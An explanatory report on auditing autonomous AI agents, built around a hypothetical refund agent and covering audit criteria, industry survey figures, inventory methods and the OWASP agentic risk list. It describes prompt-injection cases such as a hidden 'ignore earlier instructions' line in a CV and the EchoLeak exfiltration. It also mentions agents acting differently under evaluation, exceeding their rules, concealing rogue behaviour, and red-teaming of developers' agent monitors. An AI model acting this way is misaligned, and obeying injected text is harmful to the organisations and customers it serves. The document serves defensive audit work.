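# Auditing autonomous AI agents at scale: the security industry's capacity and its methods

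## What an audit of an AI agent has to establish

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it choose and carry out actions over several steps. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent can send an e-mail, change a database record or pay out money, often with nobody approving the individual steps. An audit of an agent is a systematic examination against stated criteria that ends in a conclusion based on evidence. Security firms have long audited ordinary software, and much of their practice applies to agents. But part of an agent's behaviour comes from a statistical model, and nobody can tell from the code how that model will respond to a new message.

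A hypothetical retailer runs a refund agent that reads customer email, looks up orders, sends replies and issues refunds of up to £200 without approval. It handles 10,000 messages a day and is one of the retailer's 400 agents.

### What an agent system is made of

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools for taking actions at its discretion. An audit examines the model, the scaffolding and the tools together.

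The refund agent has six parts. The model takes in text and produces more text, and in this example the retailer rents it from an AI developer. The instructions, or "system prompt", are a page of plain English in which the retailer describes the agent's job and the refund policy. Tools are functions that the model can request. One searches the order database, another sends a reply, and another pays a refund. Memory holds what the agent keeps from earlier work, either within one conversation or, in some systems, across conversations. Permissions determine which records and accounts the tools can reach. The surrounding code assembles the text for the model, carries out the model's requests and keeps the record.

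An auditor can trust the output of some tools more than others. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within bounds, sorts tools into three classes: those that fetch data the operator fully controls, those that fetch data outsiders can influence, and those that act on the world. The retailer's order database appears to belong to the first class, its inbox belongs to the second, and its tools for sending payments and replies belong to the third. In real systems, the first two classes can overlap. For example, an order record may include a delivery note that the customer typed.

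It also matters which of these parts contains a rule. Suppose the £200 limit exists only in the agent's written instructions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that such instructions guide the model's output without enforcing anything, so later text can override them. The paper studies general-purpose assistants that users extend with third-party add-ons, but the point holds for any agent that receives its rules as text. If the payment software rejects any refund above £200, the limit holds whatever the model produces. The retailer's policy document would read the same in both cases, so an auditor who read only that document could not tell which applied.

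### One message, from arrival to refund

A customer writes that a £35 kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The code around the model combines the instructions, the tool descriptions, anything relevant from memory and the customer's e-mail into one text, and passes it to the model. The model returns a structured request to look up the order, known as a tool call. Nothing has happened outside the model yet, because it cannot query the database itself. The surrounding code parses the request, runs the query and appends the result to the text.

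The model now receives the longer text and returns a second tool call, for a refund of £35. The code passes the call to the payment software, which issues the refund. In the next round, the model writes a reply to the customer. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or refuses to continue, or when the code reaches a limit on steps or cost. The sequence of inputs, outputs and tool calls is the trace of the run. It usually contains more than the customer sees, including whatever the database returned.

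Testing the model alone does not audit the agent, because the code turns text into action. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AGENTLENS*, a system for auditing agents before deployment, that harmless-looking output from the model can still lead to an insecure operation, and that a guardrail (a check meant to block unsafe actions) can stop harmful output before it has any effect. According to *Agent Audit* (2026), which presents a tool for scanning agent code, many failures come from the software around the model, such as functions that pass untrusted input to dangerous operations or configurations that grant unsafe permissions. For example, the retailer's refund tool might accept any order number, including someone else's, and questioning the model would not reveal this.

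### Four properties that make agents harder to audit

Agents have the same flaws in log-in checks and memory handling as ordinary programs, and their auditors face four further problems.

An agent's output varies between runs. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software typically samples from them, so the same e-mail can produce a refund on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday. Pirch and colleagues observe that the same add-on can lead to different tool calls depending on the surrounding text, the model and the task. A passed test therefore shows only that one run went well. If the refund agent mishandles one message in 10,000, it does so about once a day, and a trial on 100 randomly chosen messages would miss the fault 99 times out of 100. Not all of the variation is random. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian government's cyber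 security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation.

A model can treat untrusted text as an instruction. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions where the model will read and follow them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him for interview, and the model does so.

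The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection, and advises them to use ordinary, non-AI safeguards to limit what the system can do. He says a successful injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. For the refund agent, that means reading orders, writing to people from the retailer's address and paying out money. An audit therefore has to establish how much damage a successful injection could do, as well as how often one succeeds.

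A series of actions can cause harm even if each one is permitted. The refund agent is allowed to look up orders and reply to customers, but by combining the two it could send one customer's home address to another. It is also allowed to refund £200, and could do so five times on the same order if nothing in the payment software adds up the refunds. The ASD's ACSC guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches across a company. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Checking each tool separately would not reveal the problem, because installing a patch involves writing to files.

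Such chains can occur without an attacker. NIST lists a separate risk from models that pursue the wrong objective even though nobody has tampered with them. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and might disable security updates to avoid restarts.

The remaining property is that the system changes whenever its model, tools or instructions change. Developers of other software can usually say which functions an edit touches, but rewording a sentence can alter an agent's behaviour anywhere. ASD's ACSC notes that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so even a new description of an unchanged tool may shift what the agent does. The developer that rents out the model may replace it on its own schedule. Some of the assistants that Pirch and colleagues studied can install add-ons or rewrite their own code, so the system can change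 without anyone deciding to change it.

### Audits, tests and certificates

Buyers and sellers of security services use several terms loosely, though each means something different. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. The paper covers developers of the most advanced models and leaves aside companies that only deploy such models, as the retailer does, but its definition fits both.

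A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a system to find exploitable weaknesses. Testers hired by the retailer might steal the password that the refund tool uses without ever writing to the agent. In red-teaming, people or other models deliberately try to make the agent behave harmfully. A red team would instead write e-mails that persuade the agent to pay refunds for kettles nobody bought. Either exercise produces a list of what the testers managed to do, and an empty list may mean that the system is sound or only that the test was short.

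A capability evaluation measures what a model or agent can do, such as how many order queries it answers correctly. A high score is not evidence of restraint, and a more capable agent can do more damage if someone misdirects it.

A certificate is a statement that an organisation or product met a named standard, and its worth depends on what the standard covers. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the international standards body's general guidance for auditors, covers how organisations run their processes, though ISO allows its use in other audits under conditions. A retailer could keep exemplary records of who approved which agent, earn a certificate for doing so, and still run an agent that pays false claims.

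An audit can draw on all of these. What it adds is a judgement, against criteria, about what the results jointly support.

### The five parts of an audit conclusion

"The refund agent passed its audit" tells a reader almost nothing. A usable conclusion has a claim, a criterion, evidence, a degree of confidence and the conditions under which it stays valid. For the refund agent it might run as follows, with every figure invented:

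| Part | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | Instructions hidden in customer e-mail rarely cause the agent to pay a refund that the retailer's policy forbids. |
| Criterion | Fewer than 1 attack e-mail in 100 leads to a forbidden refund. |
| Evidence | The auditor sent 500 attack e-mails to a full copy of the system with test accounts; none produced a forbidden refund. The traces are on file. |
| Confidence | High for attacks of the kinds tried; low for kinds that nobody tried. |
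| Conditions | Same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and payment software; expires after three months. |

The claim has to name the system the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating an assessment of one part as enough to assess the whole. If an auditor finds that the rented model resists prompt injection, the retailer cannot assume that an agent with a payment tool attached does too.

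Fixing the criterion before the tests begin keeps the auditor from choosing a threshold that the results happen to meet. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the questions, measures and standards of success in advance, as scientists do when they pre-register a study. A criterion can also be too easy. Verifying the claim that the retailer "considered security before launch", for example, would establish little of value. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply laws and industry practice as well as the company's own promises.

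The evidence has to be good enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the work. It also has to distinguish suspected weaknesses from demonstrated ones. Lv and colleagues explain that a weakness that looks serious in the code may not be exploitable, because an attacker may have no route to it, it may depend on the agent being in a particular state, or a guardrail may block the attack. A finding is validated when somebody has triggered the weakness in a running system. A weakness that the auditor failed to trigger may still be exploitable by a more patient attacker.

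How much confidence the evidence deserves depends partly on the number of attempts. If the true success rate were 1 in 100, the chance of 500 independent attempts all failing would be less than 1 in 100. Confidence also depends on how much of the system the auditor could see and how much they took on the retailer's word. An assurance level grades the audit on these last two factors. The 500 attempts used only attacks from the auditor's collection, so the result may not hold for the attacks that real attackers choose.

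An audit of an agent should state the conditions under which its conclusion holds, which ordinary software audits often leave implicit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose "live certification", under which a material change to the system automatically flags or downgrades the result until somebody reviews it. They concede that the field has not agreed on what counts as material. A new model version presumably counts, but it is less clear whether one softened sentence in the refund policy does.

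Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if that model has also been audited. The retailer can't meet this condition itself. If the model hasn't been audited, the retailer's auditor has to record as an assumption that the model is sound.

The retailer is responsible for monitoring the other conditions for every agent it runs. If each of its 400 agents changes materially once a month, about 13 audit conclusions lapse every day.

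## How fast agents are spreading and how many people can audit them

Whether anyone can redo 13 lapsed audit conclusions a day for one retailer depends on how many agents companies run and how many people know how to examine them. Nobody has a reliable figure for either, because adoption surveys measure the share of firms that have agents and workforce studies count security staff of every kind. These sources still show that many more large companies were using agents in 2026 than a year earlier, while the specialist groups that test advanced AI remain small.

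### Firms, applications and agents

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people online between 4 May and 8 June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of agents that would include the refund agent.

At organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% in 2025. At smaller organisations the share was 22%, almost unchanged. Another 33% of the large-company respondents reported pilots or experiments, which brings the share with agents to 73% if those count, and 27% reported no agents. An auditor would probably count pilots, because a pilot that reads real customer e-mail and can pay refunds carries the same kinds of risk as the finished product.

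The 40% covers companies that have scaled agents in any part of the business, and the shares for individual functions are far lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary of the survey, reports that 12% of all respondents are scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

McKinsey's figures come from survey answers, and respondents were not asked for an inventory of their companies' agents. Many respondents were senior. Of the 1,490 whose rank appears in the results for a question about personal experience of AI at work, 654 were top executives. An executive knows whether the company has an agent programme but may not know how many agents it runs. McKinsey also advises companies on adopting AI, so its respondents may be keener on AI than average.

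Tinkoff and colleagues report that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. This could add to the audit work, because a bought product may come with its supplier's own security tests, whereas a company's own staff have to test what it builds. Those staff may be the same people who are supposed to examine the agents.

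Another 40% figure, which measures something different, comes from the research firm Gartner. In August 2025, Gartner predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. The forecast counts applications, so it includes a customer-service package with a built-in agent even if the buyer never switches the agent on.

Security companies can also inspect customers' systems directly instead of asking about them. Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, collected data on agent deployments and other AI software from more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Its report, *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026), concludes that adoption has outpaced security on practically every measure. Data collected this way don't depend on executives knowing what their organisations run, but Orca's data cover only what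 its customers run on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds. They would probably miss an agent hosted by an outside supplier.

HackerOne (2026) gives a rough indication of how many AI systems each organisation runs. The company, which sells security testing, including tests of AI, surveyed more than 300 security leaders in January and February 2026. They worked in six countries, at organisations with at least $250 million in revenue, and 94% ran more AI or machine-learning systems than a year earlier. HackerOne treats two systems as a small footprint and eight to ten as a larger one. Either the hypothetical retailer with 400 agents is unusual, or respondents counted differently, for example by listing a platform that hosts 50 agents as one system. The count also includes systems that aren't agents, such as a model that scores transactions for fraud.

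These figures can't be added together because their units differ. The retailer would enter each of them in a different way:

| Source | What it counts | What the retailer would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Survey respondents | One "scaling" answer, the same for 4 agents as for 400 |
| Gartner | Business applications | Each application with an agent inside, used or unused |
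| Woo | Orca's customers | Nothing, unless it buys from Orca |
| HackerOne | Organisations with AI or machine-learning systems | One "more than last year" answer |

McKinsey's 40% can't be converted into a number of agents either, because McKinsey did not ask the companies that are scaling agents how many they have.

### What organisations say they test

HackerOne reports that 66% of its respondents formally test at least 61% of their AI systems, but its announcement doesn't give how often they test them. The retailer could be among the 66% and still leave 156 of its 400 agents untested. The announcement also doesn't define a formal test, which might be an afternoon with an automated scanner or a month of red-teaming.

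HackerOne subtracts the 66% of organisations that passed the testing threshold from the 94% that expanded, and calls the 28-point difference the "AI Security Gap". If both figures are right, between 28% and 34% of organisations expanded without passing the threshold.

HackerOne has weaker evidence that limited testing harms these organisations. According to the headline of its announcement, 89% of organisations that "lack testing" report more frequent attacks. But these organisations may test up to 60% of their systems, and 89% is the share of their security leaders who reported an AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year, not how often they were attacked. The share was 84% across all respondents, which implies about 82% for the remaining organisations. With some 300 respondents, a difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

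HackerOne also found that organisations testing 91% or more of their systems were 16% less likely to report an incident than those testing fewer. The difference may come from the testing, or from having fewer systems, which makes it easier to test them all and gives attackers less to aim at. HackerOne's figures fit the second explanation, since organisations with the larger footprint reported 82% more types of attack.

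All the coverage figures depend on organisations knowing which systems they have. Only 55% of respondents said they fully track "shadow AI", the tools that employees adopt without approval. At least 11% of respondents therefore claimed to test more than 60% of their systems without having a full list of them. The unlisted tools probably go untested, in which case these respondents' true coverage is lower than they think.

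The 2025 AI Agent Index, by academic researchers led by Leon Staufer, recorded what developers had disclosed about 30 prominent agents. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a disclosed safety evaluation of the agent's own behaviour. Developers may well have run tests that they kept private, but a buyer's auditor can't use results that only the developer can see.

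### Too few people, or too few with the right skills

ISC2, a professional body that certifies security staff, estimated in 2024 that 5.5 million people worldwide worked in cybersecurity and that organisations needed another 4.8 million. The second number is how many more people employers say they would need to be properly secure, which is far more than the number of jobs they are advertising. In 2025 ISC2 dropped the estimate and emphasised missing skills instead. In a 2025 workforce survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, and its certification arm GIAC, 52% of security leaders said that a lack of the right skills was the bigger problem, and the rest chose a lack of staff.

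The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If skills are the problem, the remedy is to train existing security workers to test agents. Training one in a hundred of the world's 5.5 million security workers would produce 55,000 agent testers, who would already know much of what they need because agents share many flaws with ordinary programs. Training providers have started to respond, for example with SANS Institute's *SEC536*, a course in penetration testing AI systems.

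However, those 55,000 people already have jobs, and any week one of them spends auditing a refund agent is a week not spent on web applications and networks, which still need as much work as before. Retraining adds capacity only if the security team has time to spare or someone else takes over the old work, and there is a shortage of people to do that. In its 2026 AI survey of 536 cybersecurity and IT respondents, SANS Institute reports that security teams adopted AI for their own work faster in 2026 than in any earlier year, and that the governance and workforce arrangements meant to support this had not kept up. This suggests a further demand on their time, since the teams that would audit other departments' agents are still working out how to run their own.

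The organisations behind these figures also have commercial interests. SANS sells courses and ISC2 sells certificates, so both gain when employers conclude that their staff lack skills. HackerOne gains when employers conclude that they test too little. These interests don't make the survey answers false, but they may influence which questions the organisations ask.

It is also unclear what an agent tester should learn. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, argues that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Results have more sources of variation when the test covers a whole system instead of a model, and more still when it covers several agents working together. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing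 control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test settings. If they are right, a course can teach people to find particular weaknesses in an agent but not yet to show that the agent is safe.

### The independent evaluators

A handful of organisations specialise in examining advanced AI, and they raised money quickly in 2026. METR, a nonprofit, studies the most capable agents to judge whether their developers are on course to lose control of them. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its METR updates page. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), published in October, compares this with contributions of $13.6 million in all of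 2024. The comparison probably exaggerates the growth, since donors may pay out a commitment over several years.

METR's staff has not grown on that scale. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new researchers, operations staff and policy staff, but CNBC reported in October that METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

Small teams have nevertheless found serious problems. In March 2026, METR reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research found several weaknesses in three weeks. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, two METR employees and a contractor worked on the investigation report.

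These results support the view that skill matters more than the number of people, at least for finding faults, but they don't show that one person can cover a whole system in three weeks. Capacity is also limited, since 50 people working in pairs for 52 weeks a year could complete only about 430 three-week exercises, roughly one for each agent at the hypothetical retailer.

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), has changed its legal form in order to grow. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it would become a public benefit corporation, which can take investment while keeping a stated public purpose. It was also setting up a team to build products, starting with software that monitors agents. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a Washington office and further hiring for later in the year. In November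 it described a pilot in which six evaluators spent four months examining OpenAI's training, evaluations and internal use of its models. If all six worked full time, the pilot took two person-years for a single developer.

Vals AI builds industry-specific benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. According to CNBC, the company grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding in August. On its website, Vals AI argues that companies feel pressure to spend on AI with no way to measure the return, and that model developers often produce or run the benchmarks themselves. Vals AI's benchmarks measure how well a model does a job, so they are capability evaluations rather than security tests.

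Transluce, a nonprofit research group that depends on donations, develops tools for examining AI systems. In *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, it proposes to spend 60% of new money on expanding its research, including hiring more engineers and increasing its computing budget tenfold. Another 15% would go towards applying its methods to new models and urgent public concerns. That split is reasonable if better tools later save evaluators time, but most of the money would not pay for evaluations in the near term. FAR.AI, a safety research group, obtained more than $30 million in similar funding commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

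Most of this work concerns the companies that build advanced models. It could help the retailer indirectly, because an audit of the rented model would leave the retailer's own auditor with one less assumption to make. But METR is unlikely to examine a refund agent, so the retailer would turn to a security firm or a large consultancy. CNBC includes consultancies such as Accenture among the evaluators, and Anthropic is paying Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to place staff inside Anthropic. When developers hire specialists this way, fewer are available to everyone else, at least until more people train.

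Developers' own safety staff are hard to count. In Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and counted generously, including fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figure was too low but declined to supply a better one. Even an accurate count would include both people who train models to behave well and people who test them, and few of either group would be free to examine another company's agents.

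### Time, access and computing power

More people would not necessarily mean more testing. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some evaluators report that they now get days to examine a model before release, down from weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage cap, which would also apply to any new colleagues, stops them from running large evaluations in the time available.

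Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that these limits exist because companies let evaluators in voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. The retailer's auditor is in a better position because the retailer owns the instructions, the tools and the payment software, and can give an auditor a test copy for as long as the work takes. But the retailer doesn't control the model it rents, and a large test could run into the developer's usage limits or become expensive.

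Good test material can be costly as well. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Testing a refund agent doesn't require flaws like these, but an auditor still has to pay for every run of the model. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the operating costs of AI, including charges for running models, already restrict its use at about 20% of respondents' organisations.

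### The missing count of agent auditors

Nobody appears to have counted the people qualified to audit an AI agent, partly because the field has no accepted definition of such an auditor. The work requires skill in breaking into payment systems, writing e-mails that mislead a language model, and judging how much 500 failed attacks prove. One person may have all three skills, but an employer's records would probably list that person as a penetration tester.

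Partial counts of auditors and agents are possible. Training companies could publish how many people pass courses in testing AI, though passing a course doesn't show that someone can examine a live system. CNBC reports that California's governor has signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors, which may in time produce a list of names. Agents might be easier to count, since each organisation could in principle count its own, but the 45% of HackerOne's respondents who don't fully track unapproved AI would struggle to.

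Without totals for agents and auditors, we can't calculate the ratio between them, but the growth rate gives some idea of the pressure on auditors. The share of large-company respondents whose organisations were scaling agents rose by almost half between 2025 and 2026. If each of those companies had kept the same number of agents, the number of auditors would have had to grow by almost half in a year to maintain coverage. These companies were presumably adding agents, so the increase needed was larger.

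## Scoping the audit: inventory, permissions and access

Auditors are scarce, so an organisation has to decide what they should examine before the audit starts. Security firms call this scoping. It has six steps: find the agents, name an owner for each, list what each one can read and do, trace how an outsider's text could lead to a harmful action, write the criteria, and agree on the auditor's access. An agent missed in the first step is left out of all the others, so nobody tests it.

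### Finding the agents

The hypothetical retailer knows of 400 agents and may have more. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents, according to a survey commissioned by Strata, an identity-software vendor. Records lagged behind at 32% of organisations, and 8% had no registry. The shares for the different registry types add up to 153%, so some organisations evidently keep several partial lists.

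An auditor therefore compares the retailer's list with other evidence, such as credentials. An agent needs a key or a permission to reach company data. Often an employee grants that permission, called an OAuth grant, by clicking "allow" when an outside tool requests access to her account. According to *AI agent discovery* by Okta, an identity company, Okta's browser plug-in captures these grants and tags those that go to AI tools. The plug-in runs only in browsers that the employer manages, so it would miss a grant made on a home computer. Activity logs may not reveal the agent either. CloudEagle, a software vendor, describes a manager who builds an agent to update sales leads. The agent uses her OAuth grant, so all its actions appear under her name.

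Network traffic can reveal agents that nobody registered. Microsoft offers a preview tool that inspects internet traffic, identifies agents and traces each one to a user, device and program. For agents on employees' computers, the tool works only if the device has Microsoft's client software and the company decrypts the traffic. It would miss an agent whose model and tools all run on the same machine, since nothing crosses the network. Some companies route agents' tool calls through a gateway that records them, but Speakeasy, which sells such software, acknowledges that a gateway covers only the traffic passing through it.

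Vendor consoles are more reliable, but each covers only one platform, and the auditor has to know that the retailer uses that platform. Platforms for building agents, such as Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio, record each agent's owner and permissions. Some services also label agents' actions. Strac, a data-security vendor, points out that GitHub's enterprise audit log marks events caused by its Copilot coding agent.

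A search of code repositories for software that calls a language model will find agents the retailer's engineers built, including some nobody runs any more, but it will miss programs whose code is stored elsewhere. For example, the sample output on PyPI's *AgentDiscover Scanner* page lists a running program named "trading-bot" that has a live connection to OpenAI but no known owner and no source code in the repositories searched.

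Employees' computers are harder to search. Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. Both programs hold a connection open and run commands, so their behaviour alone doesn't distinguish them. Canale and Soulis built a Windows detector that also checks which service a program contacts, what software the computer has installed and how that software is configured. They tested it five times on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads. Two rules based on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. The detector flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs.

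Even so, only about one scan in three caught an agent that worked intermittently. The detector runs hourly, so if scans were independent, the eight in a working day would catch such an agent 96% of the time. An agent that runs for one minute a month would probably go undetected. Canale and Soulis consider their test too small to rank detectors.

The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many agents both missed. Suppose a search of network traffic finds 50 unregistered agents, a search of credentials finds 40, and 20 appear in both. The credential search found 20 of the 50 agents in the traffic search, or 40%. If the two searches are independent, the credential search also found about 40% of all unregistered agents, so the total is about 100. The searches found 70 between them, which leaves about 30. The real number is probably higher, because both searches tend to miss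 agents on home computers.

ASD's ACSC recommends regularly comparing the registry with the running agents and denying access to any agent or key that isn't registered. That would stop an unregistered agent with its own credentials, but not the sales manager's agent, which logs in as her.

### Owners and permissions

Each agent needs an owner with the authority to switch it off and the duty to fix what the auditor finds. CloudEagle's example of a sales manager's agent shows what happens otherwise. The agent keeps her old access when she changes teams, and after she leaves the company it may keep running on a credential that nobody has reviewed. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 28% of respondents could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments.

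The owner and the auditor then list the data that the agent can read, the untrusted text that reaches it and the actions it can take. They should get this information from the systems that grant access, because the agent's instructions describe only what it is supposed to do. The refund agent's instructions may mention looking up one order at a time, even though its database account can open every customer's record.

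Permissions also drift after launch. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical organisation that checked its purchasing agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents came to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker who compromised a minor tool in its workflow could then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs looked legitimate because a trusted agent had taken every action. Security specialists call an agent misused in this way a "confused deputy". Credentials can also pass from one agent to another. In an example from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a coding assistant's powerful GitHub key leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover, and an attacker then gets that agent to make a private repository public.

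### Tracing paths to harm

An attack path starts with untrusted text, passes through the model and ends in a harmful action. The refund agent receives four kinds of untrusted text: e-mails, attachments, delivery notes and whatever it has stored from earlier conversations. It can take two actions that affect outsiders, replying and paying refunds. The auditor can examine the eight combinations of text and action by hand, working out for each what the text could make the agent do and which check, if any, would prevent it.

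Paths can also run through other agents. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC, an organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts customer support tickets. An attacker compromises the component and exploits the agent's stored permission decisions, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. An audit of the refund agent alone would miss the start of that path. The retailer's 400 agents have 159,600 possible one-way links between them, too many to trace without automated path discovery.

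### Checking the paths against published lists

Published lists of risks help an auditor notice kinds of attack the tracing missed. OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, crediting more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). The table groups the ten categories by what an auditor would examine, using the names in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

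| What the auditor examines | OWASP category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text and memory | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text from an attacker changes the agent's goal |
| | ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False information in memory affects later tasks |
| Tools and permissions | ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses permitted tools harmfully |
| | ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with credentials it should not have |
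| | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| Outside components | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A third-party tool, model or agent introduces malicious behaviour |
| Links between agents | ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges or alters messages |
| | ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads from agent to agent |
| Human approval | ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve harm |
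| Conduct over time | ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and may conceal it |

Sotiropoulos illustrates goal hijack with a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sends an e-mail containing a hidden instruction. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, it sends earlier e-mails and attachments out of the company. This attack also belongs under tool misuse, so a count of findings per category means little. Some categories may not apply to a given agent. The refund agent can't run code, for instance, so the scope should leave out ASI05 and give that reason.

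Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that these risks are not theoretical. They name an incident for six of the ten categories, but none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. OWASP also published endorsements of the list from companies that sell agent security, such as Zenity and Palo Alto Networks, and from a NIST specialist.

The guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners has five broader categories of risk. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency and one of those partners, announced the guidance on 1 May. Privilege risks come from excessive access and stolen identities. Design and configuration risks come from unsafe set-up, such as checking permissions only at start-up. Behaviour risks include manipulation by attackers and agents reaching a goal in ways nobody intended. GovTechReview's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected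 actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Structural risks arise when failures spread through connected agents and tools. Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish which component caused an outcome. OWASP's ten have no separate category for accountability, so an auditor who relied on them alone might not check whether the refund agent's records are good enough to investigate a disputed payment.

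ASD's ACSC acknowledges that existing catalogues may miss attacks unique to agents. It refers to OWASP's earlier list for language models and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. The newer OWASP list fills part of that gap, but a general list can't include the retailer's refund policy. If the agent rejected valid claims from customers who write poor English, it would harm them even with no attacker involved, and none of OWASP's categories clearly covers that.

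### From risks to criteria

A risk category shows where to look, but the auditor also needs a pass criterion precise enough for two auditors with the same evidence to reach the same verdict. "The agent resists goal hijack" is too vague because it doesn't specify the attacks, the harm or an acceptable failure rate. The retailer should accept no exceptions for harms that ordinary software can block completely. If a harm depends on the model's response, the retailer has to choose an acceptable failure rate. This is a business decision about losses, which the owner should make and sign.

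### How much the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains why access limits an audit's conclusions. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and study outputs. They can prove a failure exists by producing it, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can rule failures out. They also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it.

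Casper and colleagues write about models, so for them white-box access means seeing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal computations. They call source code and documentation "outside-the-box" access. For an agent system, white-box access usually means having the code, instructions and configuration in view:

| Access | What the refund agent's auditor has | What the auditor can conclude |
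|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Test customer accounts and a mailbox | Which attack e-mails produced a forbidden refund |
| Partial | The above, plus instructions, permissions and traces | Whether the model requested a forbidden refund that a later check blocked |
| White-box | The above, plus code and configuration in a test copy | Whether every route to a payment passes through the £200 check |

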